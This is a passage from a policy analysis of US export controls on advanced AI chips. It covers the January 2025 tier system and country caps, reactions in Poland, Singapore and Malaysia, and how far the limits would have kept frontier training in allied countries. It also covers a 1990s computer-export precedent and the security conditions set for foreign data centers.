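Poland had no more success. In January 2025 the US promised further consultations, according to the *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025) from Poland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, later said that the Biden administration could not give a specific reason for putting Poland in Tier 2. Froggyweb reported that Gawkowski then raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris, and that Standerski saw "a big chance" of Poland moving up a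 tier. Because the US had published no criteria, personal lobbying was the obvious approach, and it is easier for some countries than for others.

A doubled cap or approval as a national validated end user would have let a country get more chips, but would not have moved it into Tier 1. Its companies would still have had little chance of getting the weights of the most powerful closed models.

Harithas recommended clear "graduation requirements", or at least an intermediate Tier 2A with higher caps and faster approvals for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. This seems sensible even from Washington's point of view, since a government has more reason to tighten its controls if it knows what it will get in return.

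### Dependence on a supplier that can change its terms

Balakrishnan objected more generally that any of about 200 countries can write export controls without consulting the others. Singapore's law implements controls that groups of countries have agreed on, but the government said it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral rules. Balakrishnan argued that small states have to rely on international law and shared rules.

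Singapore's experience supports this argument. BIS put the country in Tier 2 in January 2025 and dropped the tiers in May. By the end of the year, Singapore was the only Southeast Asian member of Pax Silica, an American agreement with trusted partners on AI supply chains (Ang 2025, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*). Less than a year later, BIS named it a diversion risk and required licenses. Someone who began planning a data center in 2024 would have seen the rules change three times in 22 months.

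The US can also cut off access to AI models. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models, then lifted the restriction within weeks. Members of the European Parliament responded by questioning Europe's reliance on American AI, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. China Daily (2026) reported that Virkkunen again described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The restriction applied equally to Germans and Poles, which suggests that Tier 1 status would have given less security than the countries outside it imagined.

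The Gulf states had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, and Harithas thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome the clarity of the new rule, but also expected the Gulf states and India to privately resent that their AI plans depended on Washington's goodwill.

### Unlikely to succeed or forbidden to try

Supporters of the caps could point out that hardly any Tier 2 country had a realistic prospect of training a frontier model. Harithas replied that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". Harithas thought that people cooperate with a system more willingly when its greatest benefits seem within reach, and gave the example of American children, who are not told that they cannot become president even though almost none of them will.

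In Poland, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who had led a state-funded AI research center, concluded from the rule that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

The rule exempted open models, so a developer in India could still try to rent chips for a frontier training run, but Harithas doubted that the exemption would help much. The developer would have had to convince the cloud company beforehand that it would publish the model's weights. If the developer later changed its mind, the cloud company could be in trouble, so the company might prefer to refuse the job.

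The freedom to try also has some practical value. A training run that no Polish company could afford in 2025 might be affordable by 2030, as chips improve and developers need less computing power for the same result. Harithas conceded that offending Tier 2 countries might be acceptable if artificial general intelligence were only two or three years away.

### Singapore and Malaysia after November 2026

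BIS gave a reason for singling out five countries (Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, Singapore and Malaysia) in November 2026, so their governments could respond to a specific charge. When it reviews license applications, BIS will consider how well a country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). This gives all five a reason to cooperate, although it is not a promise to take any of them off the list.

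A Singapore government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" that did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the US check how companies there used AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, wanted to secure "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (CNA, 2026, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

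Malaysia had already tried to show that it was cooperating. In July 2025 it began requiring companies to give 30 days' notice before exporting American AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). BIS still put Malaysia on the list. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply with the new rule. But the ministry had 117 approved data center projects to notify, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), and it was still asking Washington how the rule applied to data centers that serve third parties.

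Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule because it did not know who was importing the chips, and that it had asked the US for a list, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The request can be read as supporting both the complaint that Washington expects foreign governments to enforce rules without giving them the information they need and the American worry that nobody in Malaysia was keeping track.

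The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's position that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies making chips there export them only to the United States. It would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The November rule covers chips sent to Malaysia, not chips made there, so Anwar's position was not a refusal to comply with it.

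### Two ideas for greater independence

Harithas predicted that several Tier 2 countries would respond to the caps by choosing a "Third Way". They would work together to build a less advanced set of AI technologies, good enough for most uses and outside American control. Most commentary assumed that Tier 2 countries would either try to get into Tier 1 or turn to China.

At first, countries in the middle tier would buy all the American chips they could, and governments would reserve them for national projects. Neighbors might share data centers to get around the limits on each country. Later, they would fund the development of their own chips, designed for particular industrial or commercial tasks rather than to compete with Nvidia's best. Some might use RISC-V, an open standard for processor design that American companies do not control, though Harithas warned that AI chips based on it were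 at an early stage. The precedent was China, which began a huge drive for self-sufficiency after the US sanctioned Huawei and ZTE.

Manufacturing is a weak point in this plan. Singapore's chip factories, for example, mostly make older kinds of chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. The leading factories are in Tier 1 countries, and a powerful AI chip made there with American technology would fall under US export law regardless of who designed it.

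Harithas's prediction was never tested, because BIS dropped the rule three months later. Harithas had thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand it. Some of the governments concerned then moved closer to Washington. Israel and Singapore joined Pax Silica, and *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (Bermingham, 2025) reports that the EU's trade deal of August 2025 included $40 billion of American AI chips and security standards to keep technology from leaking. This is only weak evidence against Harithas, because no caps were in force at the time.

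*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., November 2025), published by an institute at Oxford, proposed a more ambitious plan in which "bridge powers" would train frontier models together. These countries have considerable talent and computing power but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone, so the term covers France and Canada as well as India.

The proposal starts from a dilemma. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks losing access or having to accept bad terms, but a country that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. The less advanced technologies that Harithas described would not solve this problem, because a country using them would still be behind.

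The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same no matter how many people use it. The researchers projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and the cluster for it about $21 billion. They counted 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. But the EU planned five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips, which a partnership could share.

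They also hoped to attract researchers home, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies.

The plan would not end dependence on American chips. According to two of its notes, sufficient computing power in practice means US-produced chips, and the European figures assume continued access to them. The January 2025 rule's control on model weights would also have made it hard for the partners to share a closed frontier model trained in Germany with Polish or Indian companies.

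### Demand, exceptions and diversion

Defenders of the rule could answer that the limits were generous. Standerski said in January 2025 that Poland was using fewer than 5,000 H100s, less than 10% of what it could import under the cap. Chips already in the country did not count toward the limit. Standerski agreed that the cap would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next, but called it a long-term problem. The defenders' argument is weaker for India and Malaysia, which had much larger plans.

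Countries could also get chips beyond the cap through approved operators. Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that most industry demand for advanced chips there came from American cloud companies, which could apply for universal approval. This largely addresses the worry about running out of chips, but it does less to reduce dependence on the United States, since American companies would own most of the chips and the US government could withdraw the approvals.

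Diversion is the best argument for restricting some of these countries. Nvidia billed 22% of its revenue in one quarter of 2024 to customers in Singapore, but less than 1% of its revenue came from chips shipped there. Tan explained that multinational companies often handle billing in one office and have the goods delivered elsewhere. That explanation is reasonable, and the figures don't prove smuggling, but they do show why it is hard to tell from sales records where chips end up. Malaysia was investigating several entities linked to Megaspeed when Johari asked for the list of importers.

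The same argument does little to justify the treatment of Poland, Israel or Switzerland. BIS left all three out when it named countries for their diversion risk in November 2026. Supporters of a worldwide rule would say that smugglers move to whichever country has no controls, but that reasoning supports requiring licenses in Spain as much as in Portugal.

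## Would the limits have kept frontier AI in allied countries?

Supporters and opponents of the January 2025 rule both assumed that its limits would change where companies put chips and trained models. BIS never enforced the limits, so the evidence consists of estimates of where chips went without them, calculations based on the limits, and the record of an earlier US tier system for powerful computers.

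Keeping frontier AI "in allied countries" could mean that the computing power is in the United States, that it is somewhere in Tier 1, or that Tier 1 companies own it wherever it is. A rule can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a Microsoft data center in Malaysia is owned by a Tier 1 company but is outside Tier 1, while a Singaporean company's data center in Frankfurt is in Tier 1 but is not owned by a Tier 1 company.

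### Where the chips went without the limits

When the rule appeared, over 50% of the world's AI data center capacity, measured by electrical power, was in the United States and over 75% was in Tier 1, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS.

The newest estimates come from counting chips. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the research group Epoch AI could use customs records to estimate where the chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

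These figures leave about 18% for all other Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries combined, so Tier 1 received between 72% and 90% of the total.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Measure | Around the time of the rule | Newest estimate |
|---|---|---|
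| Located in the United States | Over 50% of data center capacity | 72% of computing power added since 2022; 78% in the first half of 2026 |
| Located in Tier 1, including the United States | Over 75% of data center capacity | 72% to 90% of computing power added since 2022 |
| Owned by the five largest US cloud and internet companies | 63% of computing power (early 2024) | 71% (end of 2025) |

The first two rows use different units, megawatts and chips, so they do not show that the American share grew from 50% to 72%. The rise from 72% to 78% is better evidence of growing concentration, because both figures come from the same customs analysis. An earlier count by Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. That count is less reliable, because *Trends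 in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world total.

Training is even more concentrated than chips. Using Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The other 18 members of Tier 1 account for very little, so keeping frontier AI in allied countries has so far meant, in practice, keeping it in the United States.

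Chinese developers can make heavy use of AI chips even if American companies own a large share of them, because most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Chip Owners*, 2026). CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, which could power about 450,000 H100s. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes Chinese models running on American infrastructure.

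### How much the ratios would have changed

Computing power became more concentrated in the United States after BIS dropped the rule, so the rule's ratios were not necessary for that concentration. Chips that went to neither the United States nor China made up 18% of the total. Even if all of them had gone to Tier 2 countries, the Tier 2 share would have been below the 25% that the rule allowed a universal validated end user to place there.

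A typical hyperscaler could have expanded a lot in Tier 2 under the ratios. Suppose a company owned a million H100 equivalents, with 78% of them in the United States, 12% elsewhere in Tier 1 and 10% in Tier 2. It could have tripled its Tier 2 computing power, from 100,000 to 300,000 H100 equivalents, before reaching the 25% limit, even if it added none elsewhere.

The ratios mattered more for companies with large projects in a single country, such as Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS thought Oracle could have stayed within the 7% limit by building more in Tier 1, but that would have required a lot of new investment.

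For companies based in Tier 2 countries, the caps and approval process mattered more than the ratios. Patel and colleagues estimated that AI chips would account for more than 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in Tier 2 by 2027, enough for over 3 million H100s. They did not think all of it was at risk, because American hyperscalers were behind many of the projects. CSIS expected local operators with empty buildings and loans to repay to lease space to Tier 1 companies that already had approval, so an American company might own the chips in a Malaysian operator's building. CSIS also expected some projects to move from Southeast Asia to Australia, which had about 3 gigawatts planned.

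So the limits would probably have changed who owned the chips more than where they were located, and some of the chips that did move would have gone to other Tier 1 countries instead of the United States. This is an inference from forecasts made in early 2025.

The high American share in 2026 is also imperfect evidence of what would happen without limits, because weaker controls remained in place after May 2025. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licenses for their chips, and other foreign buyers may have held back because they expected new rules.

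### What a country could train with its cap

A country that used its entire cap for one cluster of 50,000 H100s could have trained a model above the rule's own threshold. At 40% of full speed for 90 days, the cluster would perform

50,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

No known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations when BIS set it, so the cap was large enough to match the frontier of January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to exceed the threshold, and Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

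xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Developers publish little about their training, so this is an extrapolation.

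The table shows how long three training runs would take on two clusters. One uses a country's whole ordinary cap, and the other has the 320,000 H100s that a single national validated end user could have held in 2027. Both run at 40% of full speed.

| Training run | Operations | 50,000 H100s | 320,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's threshold | 10^26 | 58 days | 9 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 10 months | 46 days |
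| Frontier in mid-2026, on trend | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 years | 7.5 months |

The ordinary cap would thus have kept a country well below the frontier of 2026. Longer training runs would have helped only a little. Epoch AI expects runs to approach nine months around 2027 and thinks that going beyond that length would not make economic sense. In nine months, 50,000 H100s could perform about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, slightly fewer than it took to train Grok 4.

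The limit for a national validated end user was much looser. By 2027, an approved company in India or the Emirates could have had enough chips to repeat a 2026 frontier training run in less than eight months. A condition of validation barred such companies from training closed models above the threshold outside Tier 1. Unlike a shortage of chips, which would have prevented such training without enforcement, this condition would have depended on operators complying and on BIS inspectors noticing if they did not.

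A frontier developer also needs chips for more than one training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that AI companies test many training methods on a smaller scale before they commit to a large run. They need still more chips to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, about twice the ordinary cap, and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 34 times the cap. A Tier 2 country could therefore have trained a model that was impressive by the standards of early 2025, but it could not have supplied a company like OpenAI with enough chips.

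### A fixed cap in a growing market

The cap allows fewer chips as chips become more powerful. CSIS converts the cap of 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 B200s, 13,000 GB300s, or roughly 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027.

CSIS is only partly right to treat this as a sign that the cap was becoming stricter, because what a country loses depends on how it uses the chips. A country that buys 13,000 GB300s gets the same total processing performance as one that buys 50,000 H100s, but the GB300 gets its high rating from calculations on 4-bit numbers, at which it is unusually fast. On 16-bit numbers it is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 13,000 of them would do the work of about 33,000 H100s. A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers would lose a third of the cap's value by buying the newer chip, while a company that runs models with 4-bit numbers would lose nothing.

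The larger effect comes from the growth of computing capacity elsewhere. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, and one country's cap is 0.3% of that. If capacity kept growing at the same rate for two more years, the cap would be 0.03% of the total.

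But the caps set no limit on Tier 2 as a whole. If all of its roughly 150 countries had reached their caps, they would have imported 7.5 million H100 equivalents, or 44% of that 17.1 million. This would not have happened, because most of them had no use for so many chips. The caps were designed to prevent a very large cluster in any one country under ordinary licenses, and demand would have determined Tier 2's total share.

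### The falling cost of catching up

Egan uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a country limited to 50,000 H100s could match Grok 4 with a 90-day training run about 14 months after Grok 4's release.

The delay gets longer for later models because the compute used in frontier training runs grows faster than efficiency improves. With that compute growing fivefold a year and the amount needed for a given capability halving every eight months, the country would need about 32 months to match a frontier model of mid-2026 and more than four years to match one of mid-2027. Under a fixed cap, it would eventually reach every level of capability but fall further behind the leaders. Both calculations assume that the two trends continue and that the cap never rises.

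A delay of one to four years is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models the falling cost of copying a capability and the growing number of governments and groups that find it worth acquiring. As that number grows, enforcement takes more work, and controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same. Sytsma concludes that export controls provide a limited period, which governments should use to put safeguards on the later steps toward harm. For biological weapons, for instance, that could mean controlling laboratory materials that remain scarce after the models are common.

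Some catching up happens faster than the average trend suggests. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, gets comparable results on several benchmarks, mainly because its developers selected their training data carefully. The two models may still differ a good deal in practice, since those benchmarks don't cover everything a model can do. But anyone in a Tier 2 country can download OLMo without training anything, and no limit on chips would have changed that.

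The answer therefore depends on what the limits were for. If the aim was for the United States and its allies to have the best models at any given time, a fixed cap would have helped more and more over time. If the aim was to keep a specific dangerous capability out of other countries, the cap would have helped for a year or a few years.

### Running models and learning from attempts

BIS designed the limits around large training runs, but developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways. One is to let the model reason at length before it answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that succeeded.

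In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND argues that models that compute for longer before answering strengthen the case for chip controls. A model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one occupies its chips ten times as long, so a country short of chips can serve fewer users. AI also increasingly helps with AI research, and a developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI agents to work on the next model.

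That argument supports limiting a country's total computing power, but not limiting the size of individual clusters. Producing attempts for reinforcement learning mostly means running a model, which doesn't require one large cluster. Several companies in one Tier 2 country could each have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, produced attempts in separate data centers, and sent them to one place to update the weights. The updated weights would have to go back to each data center from time to time, which is slower than working in a single cluster but feasible. BIS's reason for considering such small orders safe is weaker when less of the work has to happen in one place.

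Companies may also spread out their data centers to run models near their customers, or in countries whose laws require data to stay there. The ratios counted all controlled chips, whether a company used them to train models or to run them. A company with fast-growing business in Brazil and India might therefore have reached its limits without training any models there. So far companies have not spread out on a large scale, since the American share of new chips was still rising in early 2026.

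### Electricity abroad

Companies also look abroad because they cannot get enough electricity at home. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues described a new kind of very large campus that foreign developers proposed as a solution to American power shortages. Their main example was a planned 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" in Brazil, next to a 3-gigawatt substation with ample unused wind and hydroelectric power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the campus could hold about 3.4 million H100s, or 68 times Brazil's ordinary cap.

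Egan worried most about countries that have spare energy, capital and quick permits, and warned that some of them could overtake the United States in computing power without adequate safeguards. The clearest example is the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Egan proposed building more with Australia and the United Kingdom, which would ease the American bottleneck while keeping frontier training among close allies. The January 2025 rule would have encouraged this by letting a company move up to half its computing power from the United States to other Tier 1 countries.

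Cheap electricity can draw chips abroad only if there are enough chips to meet demand. By May 2026, chip production had become "a binding constraint" on new data centers, according to CNAS (2026). When chips are scarcer than power, a foreign site with cheap power still has to outbid American companies for them, and in early 2026 American buyers were evidently winning. That could change once manufacturers add capacity, which CNAS says takes years.

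Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* implies modest dispersal of AI computing power by 2031. It assigns about 15% of the world total to China, 5% to Europe and 11% to other countries outside the United States, which leaves the United States with almost 70%. It also counts planned large projects in those other countries totaling nearly 24 gigawatts, but assigns them a higher risk of never being finished than projects in the United States or Europe. If most of these projects were completed, limits on Tier 2 would matter much more in the 2030s than they would have in 2025 to 2027.

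### China

China was already barred from buying the best American chips, yet it is still the only country besides the United States that trains many frontier-class models. No limit on Poland or India could have changed this. If "keeping frontier AI in allied countries" means that no country outside that group can build models close to the best, the goal was already unachievable when BIS wrote the rule.

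China's success does not mean that a Tier 2 country could have done the same within its cap. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim pointed out that DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls tightened. For about a year, Chinese companies could also buy the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules and which Heim considered just as effective as the restricted chips. He expected the controls to have more effect later, as frontier systems needed far more chips and Chinese companies tried to serve large numbers of users.

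Smuggling added to that supply. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total AI computing power and more than 13 times the ordinary cap for a Tier 2 country. The January 2025 rule would have required licenses in the countries through which smugglers worked, so it might have held back Chinese developers more than Polish or Indian ones. The size of that difference is uncertain because small orders would still have needed no license.

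Chinese-made chips are another source of computing power. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has finished a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). Chinese chips do less work for the same electricity, so such sites have less computing power than their gigawatts suggest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That is still enough for a few large training runs, and the US government does not control who gets those chips.

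### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The United States had sorted countries into tiers for computers once before. In October 1995 the Clinton administration set up four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, whose speed it measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second:

| Tier | Examples | License needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
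| 2 | South Korea, Poland, most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya | Sales almost entirely prohibited |

In 1999 the government announced an increase in the civilian threshold for Tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300. It raised the threshold twice more in 2000, and by early 2002 the threshold had reached 190,000. The government also moved Poland up to Tier 1 in 1999, the year the country joined NATO, and merged the top two tiers in 2001.

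The thresholds rose mainly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. A threshold that had covered specialized machines soon covered business servers sold by the thousand, and manufacturers argued that licensing them was pointless. Each increase lasted only until the next generation of processors.

Auditors at the GAO criticized both the relaxation and the controls. In 1998 they found that a study the government had relied on in 1995 lacked evidence that such computers were too widely available to control, and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. In 2000 the GAO called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers together to exceed the limit for a single computer, and because MTOPS had become an outdated measure of performance.

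BIS's January 2025 rule avoided part of this problem by adding up computing power across chips, so a buyer could not get around a country's cap by ordering many weaker processors of a controlled type. Small orders still left a similar gap. AI chips are also easier to control than the business servers of the 1990s because a few companies design them and one manufacturer in Taiwan makes most of the best ones.

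However, the pressure to raise the limits would have been stronger. The civilian threshold for Tier 3 grew 27-fold in about six years, or by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year, while the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. To keep the ordinary cap at the same share of the world total, BIS would have had to raise it from 50,000 H100 equivalents to about 1.8 million within three years.

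## Do conditions on chips make foreign data centers adopt US standards?

The January 2025 rule tried to change how foreign data centers operated as well as how many chips they held. An operator that accepted American conditions could get several times as many chips as its whole country could import under ordinary licenses. The Carnegie Endowment calls this a "strategy of leverage", which uses AI exports to bargain for political and technological concessions. Rhodium Group inferred that BIS wanted to lock in American standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

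BIS dropped the rule before any operator had to meet its conditions, so the evidence comes from the text of the conditions, calculations of what they were worth, and four cases under other policies: G42 in the United Arab Emirates, the later Gulf agreements, Malaysia's permit rule, and the Megaspeed investigation in Singapore.

### What the 19 requirements covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed 19 requirements for validated end users. A few concerned eligibility and the geographic limits on chips. The rest fall into seven kinds:

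| Kind | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for its sensitive data in the cloud; a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor; logs of how customers use the system |
| Physical security | No windows in server areas; round-the-clock patrols, or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response; a plan to prevent seizure of the chips; secure shipping and disposal |
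| Staff vetting | Background checks on everyone with access; a program to detect insiders who might steal or sabotage |
| Customer checks | No chips for companies from embargoed countries or Macau; no training of the most powerful closed models for companies from outside Tier 1; no support for those countries' armed forces or spies, or for censorship and unlawful surveillance |
| Reporting | A count of the chips in each facility every six months, including lost, broken and resold ones; five years of records; cooperation with BIS audits |
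| Model weights | Storage on dedicated devices; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Chinese equipment and suppliers | No reliance on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries or Macau; reports on investors, lenders and joint ventures from those places |

Under these rules, an engineer who had worked for Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist called the Entity List, could not enter the data center without an escort. A former ByteDance engineer could enter unescorted, but only after extra vetting.

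The rule on model weights applied to any connection through which someone could copy a whole model in six months or less. Operators had to restrict such a connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, so the limit for such a model is roughly 127 kilobytes per second. That is enough to send text to about 600 people at 50 tokens a second each. Almost any commercial service would have exceeded that limit, so in practice operators would normally have had to run large models under the restriction.

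The supplier rules applied to more than the data center. Operators had to stop depending on any equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, including Huawei's and ZTE's. They also had to obey US limits on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American companies.

One requirement barred ties to "military end users", including research agreements, and may have been stricter than BIS intended. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) reads it as covering any country's military, not just those of embargoed countries. On that reading, an Indian operator could not have worked with the Indian army, and the American cloud companies that serve the Pentagon would also have failed the requirement.

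These are all standards for security and supply chains. None of them required an operator to test a model for dangerous abilities, check its answers for accuracy or make it refuse harmful requests, so a data center could have met every requirement while running a model with no safeguards. The ban on uses such as censorship comes closest, but it concerns what customers do with the chips.

The rules on Chinese customers were also looser than those on Chinese suppliers. The text expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for running models, and would have prohibited this only if the United States restricted its own data centers in the same way. A validated operator in Indonesia could have kept renting chips to a Chinese retailer that ran a shopping assistant on them, but the operator would have had to replace its own Huawei routers.

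BIS gave operators extra time to meet the most expensive requirements. According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025), they had a year from publication to comply with the paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff. That deadline would have fallen in January 2026, eight months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

### When an operator would comply

An operator has a reason to comply if the extra chips are worth more to it than the cost of compliance plus the Chinese business it must give up. Hughes Hubbard expected that sellers would also give approved buyers priority, because BIS would publish their names. In return, the operator would in effect volunteer to be subject to US law, and would have to abandon many of its ties to China, at least in AI.

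Suppose an operator can get 5,000 H100s without approval and 20,000 with it. Each chip earns $2,000 a year after electricity, staff and wear. Compliance costs $10 million a year, and the Chinese business that the conditions rule out earns another $10 million. These figures are illustrative. The 15,000 extra chips bring in $30 million, so the operator gains $10 million a year by complying. Small changes reverse the result:

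| Situation | Profit from extra chips | Compliance cost plus lost Chinese business | Net gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Operator can get 15,000 chips without approval | $10 million | $20 million | –$10 million |
| Chinese business earns $25 million | $30 million | $35 million | –$5 million |
| No limit on chips without approval | $0 | $20 million | –$20 million |

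The last row describes Malaysia, India and Poland between May 2025 and November 2026, when ordinary buyers there needed no license. Conditions influence buyers only where chips are hard to get without accepting the conditions, so selling American chips freely makes it harder to use them to spread American standards.

Guards, auditors and vetting cost a small operator nearly as much as a large one. With the figures above, an operator needs at least 10,000 extra chips to break even, so the bargain would have suited a national champion better than a start-up.

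Gibson Dunn also expected Tier 2 governments to help their companies qualify by treating China more as Washington does and, in the long run, adopting American security and computing standards. But Rhodium Group warned that American rationing would cause diplomatic trouble if governments increasingly came to see access to computing power as a right.

### When an American company takes over

A foreign data center can also meet American standards because an American company runs it. A hyperscaler would already have done much of the security work, since it sells cloud services to the US government. If it took over a local operator's customers or rented its building, more of the country's chips would be in secure data centers, even though no foreign company had changed its practices.

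This arrangement may be good enough for someone worried about stolen model weights, but those chips are not evidence that foreign operators have adopted American standards. The arrangement also gives the host country less reason to cooperate, because its own companies gain little.

The November 2026 rule encourages this outcome in the five countries where it exempts only American companies from licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes that exemption depend on reporting requirements, but not on anything like the 19 requirements that disappeared with the January 2025 rule. The US government therefore relies more on American ownership than on a written security standard.

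### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 is the best example of a foreign company changing its conduct to get American technology. The Abu Dhabi AI company, whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later G42 said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft said the partnership was backed by a binding agreement that gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about security.

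The timing fits the theory, since BIS had extended its license requirement to the Emirates only weeks before G42 announced the change. G42 also needed far more advanced chips than China could sell it.

But outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies and governments for information about what G42 removed. Press reports in 2024 said that another Abu Dhabi fund, Lunate, had taken over G42's Chinese investments. If so, the investments stayed in Abu Dhabi's hands. G42 also had other reasons to change course. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting the company, which would have hurt it much more than losing access to new chips. Microsoft's money and customers were another incentive. The case is good evidence that American pressure as a whole can change a company's behavior, but weaker evidence for the effect of conditions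 on chips.

Unlike G42, Saudi Arabia at first responded to the same license requirement by strengthening its ties with Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment reported in late 2024 that the Saudis were forming more joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime, and had recently invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. A limit on chips seems to push a country toward American standards only when it comes with a credible offer of more chips, which G42 had in 2024 and the Saudis did not.

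### The Gulf agreements since May 2025

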